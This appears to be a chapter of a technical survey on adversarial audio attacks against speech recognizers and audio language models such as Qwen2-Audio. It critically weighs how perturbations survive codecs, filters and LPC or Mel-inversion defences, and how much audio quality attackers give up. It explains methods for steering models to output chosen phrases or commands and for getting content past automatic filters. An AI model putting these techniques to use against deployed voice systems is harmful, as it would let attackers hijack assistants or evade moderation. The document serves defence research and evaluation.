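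Among the defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested on speech recognizers in 2026, a diffusion method called AudioPure worked best, with reported word error rates ranging from 21.6 to 91.7 percent. They applied AudioPure to finished perturbations. An attacker who optimized through it could do more damage, though the image results suggest that averaging over its noise would be difficult. A codec with a random bitrate is probably easier to attack, because an attacker can run every bitrate on a short list.

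## Perturbations placed in what the transformation keeps

The adaptive attacks described so far search for a perturbation that survives the transformation. An attacker can instead build the perturbation from audio content that the transformation is designed to keep.

### Why something always gets through

Any usable transformation has to keep enough of the sound for the recognizer to work with, so a perturbation placed in what it keeps can survive. For example, a low-pass filter with a 4 kHz cutoff leaves a perturbation well below 4 kHz almost unchanged, however faint it is.

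Codecs are not linear, but a similar argument applies to them. An ideal codec g would return its own output unchanged, so that g(g(x)) = g(x). If such a codec can output a recording y that sounds like the speaker's sentence but that the recognizer transcribes as the attacker's phrase, then g(y) = y and the codec gives no protection against y. Real codecs lose a little more each time they encode a recording, so the equation holds only approximately for them. In the earlier example with the codebook entries 0, 4, 8 and 12, a shift from 7.3 to 6.9 disappears because both values become 8, but a shift from 7.3 to 5.9 survives and grows because the output changes from 8 to 4.

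Whether such a recording exists depends on how much the codec transmits besides the words. At 8 kbps, it transmits 8,000 bits for each second of speech. The words in that second take only 75 bits, assuming 15 characters at 5 bits each. The remaining bits describe the voice, pitch, timing and background noise, all of which an attacker can vary. A codec that transmitted only the words would leave nothing else to vary, but it would have to contain a speech recognizer, which an attacker could try to fool directly.

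The argument also implies that an attacker who places a perturbation in what a codec keeps will tend to make it audible, because codecs keep mostly what listeners can hear.

### A neural codec against an attack that ignored it

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model. It accepts sound and text and answers in text, so it can transcribe speech and respond to spoken requests. It processes sound with the encoder of a large Whisper model. A four-second noise with no speech underneath made the model output a short wake phrase.

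To make the noise survive playback through the air, they applied random time shifts, added random noise and deleted random frequency bands while computing it. They then played it on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. The model output the phrase in all ten runs, but never did so when the noise was computed without these steps.

They also tried defenses that the attack was not designed to overcome. The table gives the percentage of ten runs in which the model still output the phrase.

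| Defense | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Sampling rate changed by a fifth | 100 | 0 |
| Noise reduction, full strength | 70 | 0 |
| Noise reduction, 75 percent or less | 100 | 100 |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0 | 0 |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50 | 0 |

EnCodec was the most effective defense. The attack survived it only at 24 kbps, where EnCodec uses 32 codebooks, and only with the original file. This agrees with the finding of Prescott and colleagues that a codec with many codebooks preserves the adversarial pattern along with the speech.

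The evidence is thin, though. The percentages describe a single perturbation, since all ten runs used the same noise and phrase and differed only in the random choices the model makes when it writes its answer. The attack also did not account for EnCodec. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew of the defense could probably get around it. They cite their own experience with time shifts, where noises computed without shifts failed when shifted, but noises computed with shifts kept working.

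### Perturbations made inside a neural codec

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, argue that earlier work concentrated on what codecs discard and overlooked what they preserve. Their attack slightly changes the vectors that EnCodec computes from a recording, then uses EnCodec to decode them into an ordinary audio file. The victim's system compresses that file with Opus, MP3 or AAC before passing it to the model. Many voice services already receive compressed audio, so an attack on them has to survive a codec even if the codec wasn't installed as a defense.

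The comparison attack computed perturbations directly on the waveform. Both attacks averaged over the same range of Opus bitrates and had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB. They targeted Qwen2-Audio, using 50 recordings of English speech. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's text appeared word for word in the model's answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Bitrate (kbps) | Opus, codec-made | Opus, waveform | MP3, codec-made | MP3, waveform | AAC, codec-made | AAC, waveform |
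|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 44 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 50 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 80 | 24 | 74 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 96 | 86 | 22 | 84 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 128 | 88 | 26 | 88 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| 192 | 88 | 26 | 90 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

At 64 kbps and above, perturbations made with the codec succeeded 80 to 88 percent of the time after Opus compression, compared with 22 to 26 percent for waveform perturbations. The codec perturbations also succeeded more often after MP3 compression at these bitrates, although neither attack was designed for MP3. At 32 kbps, MP3 stopped nearly all perturbations of both kinds.

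Roh and colleagues conclude that robustness to codecs depends on where the attacker places the perturbation, not on how the attacker optimizes it. The table supports a weaker claim. If compression limited the waveform attack, its success rate should rise with the bitrate, but it stays between 22 and 26 percent from 64 to 192 kbps. The codec-made perturbations succeeded 88 percent of the time without compression, but the paper gives no such figure for the waveform attack, which may well succeed at most about 26 percent of the time even on uncompressed audio.

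Relative to their own results at 192 kbps, the two attacks lost similar shares of their successes to Opus compression. At 64 kbps, both kept a little over 90 percent. At 24 kbps, the codec-made perturbations kept half and the waveform perturbations about two thirds, although 26 percent of 50 recordings is only 13 successes. The codec-made perturbations were clearly the stronger attack at this noise level, but it is not clear that they survived compression better.

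Any file that EnCodec's decoder produces is also the original recording plus some change to its waveform, so a waveform attack could in principle have found the same file. The two attacks did have different limits, one on the size of each sample's change and the other on the size of the changes to EnCodec's vectors, and changes with the same signal-to-noise ratio can have different peaks. Even so, when an attack with fewer options does much better, the usual explanation is that the other attack searched poorly. A defender who tests a codec only with waveform attacks may therefore overestimate how well it protects against adversarial audio.

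### Where the energy of the perturbation goes

Roh and colleagues attribute their result to how the perturbations' energy is distributed across frequencies. The codec-made perturbations had 88.4 percent of their energy below 4 kHz, where codecs spend most of their bits, while the waveform perturbations had 70.1 percent. Within a given frequency range, Opus preserved both kinds about equally well. Roh and colleagues compared the shape of each perturbation before and after compression at 16 kbps, using a score on which 1 means the same shape and 0 means unrelated shapes. Both kinds scored about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz.

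The concentration at low frequencies comes mostly from EnCodec's decoder. Each of the 128 numbers in a vector had its strongest effect on the decoder's output between about 1.8 and 2.5 kHz. Random changes to the vectors also put 92 to 93 percent of their energy below 4 kHz. The attack shifted energy further down, putting about 42 percent of it below 400 Hz, compared with 21 percent for the random changes.

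This account fits low bitrates best, since Opus drops most of what lies above 4 kHz at 16 kbps. It does not explain the gap at 128 or 192 kbps, where Opus has enough bits for everything up to 8 kHz, the highest frequency the model receives. The difference in energy is also small. At equal total energy, the waveform perturbation is only about 1 dB weaker below 4 kHz, with 70.1 percent of its energy there instead of 88.4 percent. The model's Mel-scale features may also contribute to the gap. They have more bands at low frequencies, so a perturbation there may have more influence with or without a codec.

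Placing the perturbation in what EnCodec preserves was not enough to survive Opus at low bitrates. In a separate test with 40 pieces of music, Roh and colleagues removed the averaging over bitrates from the attack. It then worked on every uncompressed recording but on none after Opus at 16, 24 or 32 kbps. With averaging, it succeeded in 17.5, 40 and 60 percent of cases at these rates. After AAC at 64 kbps, it succeeded in 47.5 percent of cases with averaging and 15 percent without. EnCodec's vectors describe what EnCodec preserves, but Opus preserves less at a low bitrate, so the attacker still had to take Opus into account.

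### The AAC exception

After AAC, the attack on Qwen2-Audio with English speech succeeded on one recording in 50. AAC stopped the attack completely on Audio Flamingo 3, another audio language model, but 54 to 66 percent of attacks on a third, Qwen2.5-Omni, still worked. With music instead of speech, the attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded in 47.5 to 89 percent of cases after AAC, depending on the bitrate and the task.

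Roh and colleagues attribute the difference between speech and music to masking. Music's steady bass hides low-frequency perturbations, so AAC preserves them. The share of perturbation energy below 400 Hz was 1.4 times as large in music as in speech. Speech hides less at those frequencies, and they argue that more of the perturbation ends up between 400 Hz and 4 kHz, where AAC's rounding removes it.

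Some of their figures fit this explanation badly. If AAC removed the perturbation because it had too few bits to keep it, a higher bitrate should have helped the attacker, but the success rate was 2 percent at every bitrate from 64 to 192 kbps. They also measured how far AAC moved the model's internal representation of the attacked speech, as a share of the distance the attack had moved it. For Qwen2-Audio that share was 10.3 percent at 96, 128 and 192 kbps. Other combinations of model and recording, on which the attack often succeeded, had shares of 5 to 9 percent, which is a small difference to explain such different success rates.

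The attack on Qwen2-Audio survived compression better with Mandarin speech than with English. It worked on seven of 24 Mandarin recordings without compression and on five after AAC at 96 kbps or more. On 25 English interview recordings, its successes fell from 23 to two. A lack of bass in speech can't explain this difference, though the numbers are very small.

AAC's success is a non-adaptive result because the attacker had averaged only over Opus. An attacker who included AAC in the average might do better, so this evidence does not show that AAC is a safe choice for a defender.

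### How far the result reaches

Each test of this attack used at most 50 recordings, and some used far fewer. The attacker had the victim model's weights, and perturbations made for one of the three models did not work on the other two. All audio was delivered digitally, without a loudspeaker or microphone. The signal-to-noise ratio was near 6 dB, so the perturbation had about a quarter of the energy of the speech. That is far louder than in Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended recognizer. Short texts were much easier than long ones. In a test with three pieces of music per length, the attack worked for texts of up to eight words at Opus rates of 24 kbps and above, but failed at 32 words.

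The approach also worked less often with other neural codecs. With Mimi or DAC in place of EnCodec, only seven of 19 attacks succeeded without compression. With Mimi, about the same number succeeded after Opus compression at 24 kbps and above. With DAC, only two succeeded at 24 and 32 kbps.

Roh and colleagues did not test whether such a perturbation survives compression with EnCodec, the defense that worked best for Sadasivan and colleagues. They changed EnCodec's vectors before the codebook lookup and compressed the results with Opus, MP3 and AAC. Codebooks that round away a small change to the waveform may also round away a small change to a vector. The closest evidence comes from Prescott and colleagues, whose waveform attack used a soft lookup and removed most of the advantage of a medium number of codebooks. Their attack only had to cause errors, which is easier than making the recognizer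 output a chosen text.

### Faster attacks through the same representation

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network to produce the changes to DAC's vectors in one pass, without a separate search for each recording. The network took less than 7 milliseconds per recording, fast enough that an attacker could alter a live call. Their version of a Carlini and Wagner attack took about 13 seconds on one-second spoken commands.

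They attacked classifiers and a speaker verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, but not transcription. On speaker verification, the attack got the system to accept a chosen wrong identity 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for Carlini and Wagner's method. On spoken commands, it produced the chosen word 77.7 percent of the time. A network that added its perturbation directly to the waveform succeeded 93.6 percent of the time, so working inside a codec gave no advantage on that task.

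Bhattacharya and colleagues did not compress the attacked recordings, measure their sound quality, or match the loudness of the attacks they compared. Their results establish that an attack through a codec's vectors can be very fast, but they are not evidence that it survives a defense.

### Changing the prosody

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) attacked recognizers by changing the prosody of speech, such as its pitch, syllable length and loudness, instead of adding noise. A speech generator produced each version from the original sentence, the speaker's voice and numbers that control the prosody. The attack searched for numbers that made the recognizer write the target phrase while keeping an automatic quality score high. It needed only the recognizer's transcripts, for an average of 1,157 versions of each recording.

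The evaluation used 500 Common Voice recordings with five target phrases each. The transcript matched the target exactly in 79.7 percent of cases on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer, and in 90.6 percent on iFlytek's commercial one. The average over five recognizers was 84.9 percent. Listeners rated the altered speech at 3.58 out of 5, close to the 3.77 they gave the originals. They rated recordings from Carlini and Wagner's attack at 1.89, though each group had only four recordings.

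Changes to prosody should pass through most input transformations. Rounding and filtering barely affect syllable length, and a speech codec has to transmit pitch and loudness for the speech to sound natural. If the changes do pass through, a detection defense would have nothing to flag. WaveGuard's LPC method discards pitch, so it would remove part of the attack, but it would keep changes in timing and loudness.

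Yu and colleagues did not test compression, resampling or filtering, so this remains a prediction. Two of their results support it indirectly. In their tests, Yang and colleagues' detector, which transcribes the first part of a recording separately, had an AUC of 0.92 against noise-based attacks but only 0.53 against attacks that altered prosody. When Yu and colleagues played the recordings through a loudspeaker two metres from a phone, 30.4 percent of the prosody attacks still worked, compared with 4.7 and 12.8 percent for two noise-based attacks.

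The attacker has less freedom in return. Success rates fell as the target phrase differed more from the spoken sentence in spelling and sound, so an attacker cannot count on turning any sentence into any command. The method also replaces the whole recording, so the attacker cannot add the attack to someone else's live speech. Because the generator produces a new waveform, the size of the change to each sample no longer measures how noticeable the attack is.

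Research on watermarks also suggests that timing survives compression. *DuraMark* (2026) describes a watermark hidden in the durations of synthetic speech. Its detector found the mark in more than 95 percent of recordings that had passed through neural codecs, including EnCodec and DAC, or neural vocoders. Detection of several older watermarks dropped sharply in some of these tests. Detecting a watermark is easier than steering a recognizer to a chosen phrase, but both depend on the codec preserving the timing of the speech.

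## How much audio quality adaptive attacks gave up

An attacker who knows of a transformation can usually overcome it by making the perturbation louder. Listeners are more likely to notice a louder perturbation, so a defense that fails to stop an attack may still make it harder to hide. Three studies measured this increase in loudness for attacks meant to make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase.

### The measured increases

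The table gives the average relative loudness of the perturbations with and without each defense. Success is the percentage of recordings transcribed as the target phrase after the transformation. The figures from Yang and colleagues are for LibriSpeech. Their figures for Common Voice are within 2 dB of these, with success rates of 90 to 100 percent.

| Study | Transformation | Undefended (dB) | Defended (dB) | Increase (dB) | Success (%) |
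|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | Shelf filters | -45.3 | -44.1 | 1.2 | 72 |
| | Rounding to 6 bits | -45.3 | -36.7 | 8.6 | 81 |
| | Resampling through 6 kHz | -45.3 | -32.7 | 12.6 | 78 |
| | LPC | -45.3 | -16.7 | 28.6 | 73 |
| | Mel inversion | -45.3 | -15.1 | 30.2 | 31 |
| Yang and colleagues | Average smoothing | -36.1 | -25.6 | 10.4 | not given |
| | Median smoothing | -36.1 | -23.6 | 12.5 | 98 |
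| | Downsampling to 8 kHz | -36.1 | -21.4 | 14.6 | 92 |
| | Rounding, q = 256 | -36.1 | -11.0 | 25.0 | 98 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Added random noise at -30 dB | -31 | not given | about 10 | not given |
| | MP3 | -31 | not given | about 15 | not given |

An increase of d decibels multiplies the amplitude by 10^(d/20), so the 28.6 dB increase for LPC makes the perturbation's amplitude 27 times larger. Speech in the recordings of Hussain and colleagues typically peaks at about 15,000 on the 16-bit scale, judging by their other figures. Relative to that peak, a perturbation at -45.3 dB has an amplitude of 81 units, and one at -16.7 dB has an amplitude of about 2,200.

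Yang and colleagues attacked a recovery defense, while Hussain and colleagues attacked a detection defense, which is harder to do. The increases in distortion were still similar for resampling, at 12.6 and 14.6 dB, but differed by more than 16 dB for rounding.

### What these levels sound like

Carlini and Wagner compare a perturbation 31 dB below the voice to the noise in a quiet room. If the voice measures 60 dB at the listener's ear, as in ordinary conversation, that perturbation would be at 29 dB, about the level of a bedroom at night. A perturbation 15 dB below the voice would be at 45 dB, closer to a quiet office.

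These comparisons make the perturbation seem quieter than it is, because relative loudness compares only the peaks. Speech has brief peaks, often about 15 dB above its average level, whereas a perturbation under an L-infinity bound can stay near its peak all the time. Its average level equals its peak if every sample sits at the bound, and is 5 dB lower if the samples spread evenly within the bound. A perturbation at -15 dB can therefore have between a third and all of the speech's energy. Consistent with this, Hussain and colleagues describe a bound of 500, which is -29.4 dB for their speech, as "fairly perceptible", though it does not drown out the speaker.

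Yang and colleagues are less concerned about loudness. They write that the human ear can ignore the extra perturbation needed to survive rounding, and that distortions between -45 and -15 dB are tolerable. But their attack on rounding exceeded that range, with distortions of -11.0 dB on LibriSpeech and -9.5 dB on Common Voice, where the perturbation's peak was 28 and 34 percent of the speech's peak. The range is the spread of distortions in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, not a finding about what listeners tolerate.

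### How much of the increase comes from the attack

The two results for rounding show how much depends on the method of attack. Yang and colleagues allowed the attacker to change each sample only by whole multiples of the rounding step q. If k is a whole number, then

$$g(x + qk) = g(x) + qk,$$

so the perturbation passes through rounding unchanged. This avoids the missing gradient, but the smallest possible change to any sample is 256 units. Pushing a sample past the next midpoint takes only 128 units on average and sometimes just one or two.

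Hussain and colleagues used BPDA, so the optimizer could change samples by any amount and take advantage of those already near a rounding boundary. Their rounding was coarser, with a step of probably 1,024. The perturbation's peak averaged 215, enough to push only about one sample in five across a boundary in any given direction. The attack still produced the exact phrase in 81 percent of cases, with an increase of 8.6 dB. Against the finer rounding, BPDA would probably also need an increase far smaller than 25 dB, although Yang and colleagues succeeded more often.

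Better optimization can make a perturbation quieter even without a defense. The CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that the recognizer already transcribes as the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that ignores a letter once it is more likely than all the others, and gave each frame its own weight so that a few difficult letters no longer made the whole perturbation louder. This lowered the average loudness from -31 to -38 dB. The improvement applies only to a recognizer that picks the most likely label in each frame, because the search procedure that DeepSpeech normally uses often returned something slightly different from the target phrase.

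The target phrase also affects audio quality. Carlini and Wagner estimate that each additional character requires about 0.1 dB more distortion. With no defense in place, making DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, its maximum, took an average distortion of -18 dB.

Each increase in the table is therefore an upper bound on what an attacker needs, and only for recordings on which the attack succeeded. The experiment doesn't establish how loud a successful perturbation would have to be for the 69 percent of recordings that did not give the exact phrase after Mel inversion.

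### Do Mel inversion and LPC resist a white-box attacker?

From attacks with three starting bounds, Hussain and colleagues conclude that transformations which rebuild speech from a "perceptually informed" description remain effective even when the attacker knows everything about the defense. The table gives the results, including the percentage of recordings that produced the exact target phrase before and after the transformation. The last column is calculated from their reported accuracy, assuming that the detector raised no false alarms on the 100 clean recordings, since it raised none in the non-adaptive test with the same thresholds.

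| Transformation | Starting bound | Loudness (dB) | Exact phrase before (%) | Exact phrase after (%) | AUC | Attacks missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel inversion | 500 | -29.4 | 34 | 0 | 0.97 | 9 |
| LPC | 500 | -29.4 | 43 | 0 | 0.94 | 28 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | -23.5 | 53 | 0 | 0.92 | 32 |
| LPC | 1,000 | -23.5 | 72 | 0 | 0.77 | 55 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | -15.1 | 100 | 31 | 0.48 | 100 |
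| LPC | 4,000 | -16.7 | 100 | 73 | 0.21 | 100 |

Their conclusion has considerable support. The attacker had full knowledge of the defense and gradients built for each transformation. Yet at a bound of 500, which defeated the three simpler transformations, no rebuilt recording produced the exact phrase. The attack also improved with larger bounds, as a working attack should. As the bound rose, the share of wrong characters fell from 51 to 29 to 3 percent after LPC and from 44 to 34 to 8 percent after Mel inversion. The perturbations that defeated the detector had more than six times the peak required against resampling and more than 25 times the peak needed without a defense.

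The first objection is that Hussain and colleagues count a defense as broken only when its AUC falls to 0.5, and a defender would have a serious problem well before that. LPC missed more than a quarter of the attacks at the lowest bound and more than half at a bound of 1,000. An attacker who is content to get past LPC half the time therefore needs an increase of at most 22 dB, instead of 28.6 dB.

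The low rate of exact phrases after Mel inversion, 31 percent, also matters little for a detector, which uses the rebuilt audio only for comparison. An assistant behind the detector would presumably act on the transcript of the untransformed recording, which matched the attacker's phrase every time at the highest bound. The transcript after Mel inversion only had to stay within the 33 percent threshold, and on average just 8 percent of its characters were wrong. The 31 percent rate would matter for a recovery defense, where the recognizer receives only the rebuilt audio. But an attacker facing a recovery defense could drop the condition on the untransformed recording, which should make the attack easier.

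The optimization may have been weak at the lower bounds. Without a defense, a perturbation with a peak of 81 was enough to produce the exact phrase from every recording. With a bound of 500 and the Mel inversion term in the loss, only 34 percent of the untransformed recordings produced the phrase. Adjusting the weights of the two loss terms during the attack, instead of keeping them equal, might have satisfied both with a quieter perturbation. Hussain and colleagues also did not test any starting bound between 1,000 and 4,000.

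Mel inversion's resistance may also depend less on the perceptual description than Hussain and colleagues suppose. The melGAN vocoder starts from the same kind of description, yet the attack by Mehlman and colleagues defeated it at a bound of about 164. The comparison is imperfect because their attack was untargeted, which is easier, but it suggests that Griffin-Lim's errors cause much of the resistance.

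### Removing what people cannot hear

A defense that deletes only inaudible sound would test the perceptual argument more directly. *Dompteur* (2021) describes one for the Kaldi recognizer. It removes everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz and everything below the masking threshold, and the developers retrained Kaldi on the filtered audio. A setting Φ raises the threshold by a given number of decibels, so the filter also deletes some sounds people can hear.

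The adaptive attack ignores the gradient wherever the filter deletes the sound, and so concentrates on what remains. It tried to make the recognizer transcribe 50 sentences of about five seconds each as "send secret financial report". The developers ran it with four step sizes for up to 2,000 steps and kept the quietest success for each sentence. They measured loudness by the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which computes the ratio in decibels for every stretch of 16 milliseconds and averages the results:

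$$\mathrm{SNRseg} = \frac{10}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in S_k} x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in S_k}\delta_i^2},$$

where $S_k$ is the k-th of K segments. A higher value means a quieter perturbation. Noise in a pause lowers this ratio far more than it lowers the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, because each segment counts equally.

| Recognizer | Successes out of 50 | Average SNRseg (dB) |
|---|---|---|
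| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Filtered, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 | -4.7 |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 | 27 | -7.1 |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 | -15.6 |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 | none |

An attack that hid its perturbation below the masking threshold but was not adapted to the filter never succeeded against the filtered recognizer. The adaptive attack succeeded on all 50 sentences at Φ = 0. Its perturbation was only 2.4 dB louder than that of the ordinary attack on the undefended recognizer and 5.3 dB louder than that of the hidden attack. Removing inaudible sound therefore did little by itself to make the attack louder.

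Noise energy increased much more when the defense deleted audible sound. The paper reports an average increase of 21 to 24 dB, which corresponds to the results at Φ = 12 and is based on two successful attacks. The defense did not greatly reduce accuracy for ordinary users. The word error rate on clean speech was 5.9 percent for ordinary Kaldi, 6.1 percent at Φ = 0 and 7.8 percent at Φ = 14. But the developers warn that testing other sentences might reveal successful attacks even at the highest setting.

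The attack's step size had almost as large an effect as the defense. Against ordinary Kaldi, attacks with the smallest and the largest step both succeeded on all 50 sentences, but the average SNRseg was 5.8 dB with the smallest and -13.7 dB with the largest. Against the filter at Φ = 6, the smallest step succeeded on only 10 sentences and the largest on 43. Testing only small steps would therefore have made the defense look strong, while testing only large steps would have led to a great overestimate of how loud the perturbation had to be. WaveGuard's adaptive attack used a single step size.

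### Automatic scores for quality and intelligibility

Peak levels and signal-to-noise ratios treat all frequencies alike, whereas PESQ models human hearing. It aligns the altered recording with the original, estimates how loud each would sound in every hearing band, and converts the differences into a score from about 1 to 4.64. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how well people could understand the words. It measures how closely the rise and fall of energy in each band matches the original over stretches of about 0.4 seconds, with a score near 1 for a close match.

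Prescott and colleagues measured both scores on their recordings before applying any codec, for the untargeted PGD attack on Whisper and for random noise within the same bound.

| Bound | Loudness (dB) | PESQ, noise | PESQ, attack | STOI, attack | Whisper WER, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | -60 | 4.30 | 4.12 | 0.997 | 38.5 |
| 0.005 | -46 | 2.97 | 2.85 | 0.982 | 76.8 |
| 0.01 | -40 | 2.23 | 2.16 | 0.965 | 82.1 |
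| 0.02 | -34 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 0.932 | 95.5 |

PESQ fell from near perfect to poor while STOI stayed above 0.93, so the recordings became noisy but people could probably still follow the words. This may suit an attacker who wants listeners to hear the original sentence. Even a perturbation at -46 dB, quieter than the average one in WaveGuard's undefended test, lowered PESQ to 2.85. The attacks on LPC and Mel inversion were at least 17 dB louder than the loudest perturbation in the table, so their recordings would probably score near the bottom of the PESQ scale. However, Carlini and Wagner's attack also minimizes the perturbation's total energy, so it may sound better than PGD at the same peak.

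At equal bounds, random noise scored slightly better than the attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that its attack scored better than random noise at equal energy. Its perturbations avoid the highest and lowest frequencies by design, which helps their PESQ score. The two findings don't conflict, because an attack that fills its bound can also have more energy than random noise within the same bound.

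PESQ and STOI can also measure how much the defense degrades the audio. The speech Whisper received after Opus compression at 4.5 kbps had a STOI of 0.73, compared with 0.96 for Mimi, and the PESQ scores differed in the same direction. Nobody has to listen to that audio, so the damage matters only if it causes transcription errors. The quality the attacker gives up is in the recording before the transformation, which is what a person would hear. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) makes a similar separation for attacks on programs that clean up noisy speech, reporting how closely the output matches the attacker's speech separately from how much the perturbation alters the input.

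None of these scores can replace human listeners. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had people rate how similar the clips sounded in 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music. It compared the ratings with existing automatic measures and concluded that music needs a measure closer to human judgment.

### Masking and listening tests

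Masking can make a perturbation less noticeable without making it quieter. Olivier and Raj left results for the masked attack out of their evaluation because it needs the same signal-to-noise ratio as the ordinary attack, so their measure would not have shown any benefit.

Qin and colleagues tested perturbations that had to survive simulated rooms, and listeners usually noticed them even with masking. Listeners judged the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one in 91 percent of direct comparisons. They judged the unmasked version different from the clean recording 95 percent of the time and the masked version 71 percent of the time. When asked to pick the original from a pair, they were right 97 percent of the time against the unmasked version and 89 percent of the time against the masked one.

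Listening test results depend strongly on what listeners are asked to do. A person asked to find the altered recording in a pair will be much more alert than someone who hears a single file in passing. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) gave 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers several tasks, including judging whether a single recording was clean and transcribing what they heard. Only the first task shows whether listeners notice the perturbation without a reference. Transcription shows whether the perturbation hides the speaker's words, and people may transcribe a sentence perfectly while hearing obvious noise.

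### When an audible perturbation still works for the attacker

The filtered Kaldi recognizer was designed to force perturbations into the audible range, not to make attacks impossible. Its developers argue that an audible attack loses much of its harm, but that depends on whether someone is listening and what they would make of the noise.

People can hear a perturbation without suspecting a command. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested six recordings that the recognizer always transcribed as the attacker's phrase. For each one, 25 people listened three times. They first reported anything abnormal, then were told that the recording contained a voice and wrote down any words they heard, and finally picked the hidden phrase from a list of eight. Even after being told about the voice, only one or two people chose correctly for five of the six recordings, fewer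 than the three or so expected from guessing.

The attacker can also choose a sound in which noise is less conspicuous. The same paper suggests birdsong, or playing the recording over a telephone, where people expect poor sound. In the tests on Kaldi, music hid the perturbation much better than speech did. Without a defense, the average SNRseg was 23 dB for music and 5.8 dB for speech. With the filter at Φ = 0, attacks on music succeeded every time at 26 dB, so the defense didn't make the perturbation any louder. With stronger filtering, at Φ = 12, only 3 of 50 attacks on music succeeded, at an average of 1.9 dB.

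An attacker who wants to disrupt a recognizer may not need to hide the noise. Sadasivan and colleagues played adversarial noise from a laptop while someone else used an audio language model on a phone. This degraded the model's transcription significantly more than random background noise did. The user would hear the noise but might take it for ordinary interference and blame the model.

The codec-made perturbations of Roh and colleagues, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 dB, would be useful mainly when a recording reaches a recognizer before any person hears it. For example, Olivier and Raj mention platforms that automatically reject recordings with hateful content. Someone trying to get such speech past the check only needs an audience willing to put up with some hiss. A voice assistant in an empty room will also act on a command that sounds obviously wrong.

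Forcing an attacker to make audible changes protects best when people will listen closely to the altered speech, such as a witness statement or a broadcast interview. A perturbation at -15 dB would probably lead someone to check such a recording against its transcript. At -44 dB, which was enough to defeat WaveGuard's filters, far fewer people would have a reason to check.
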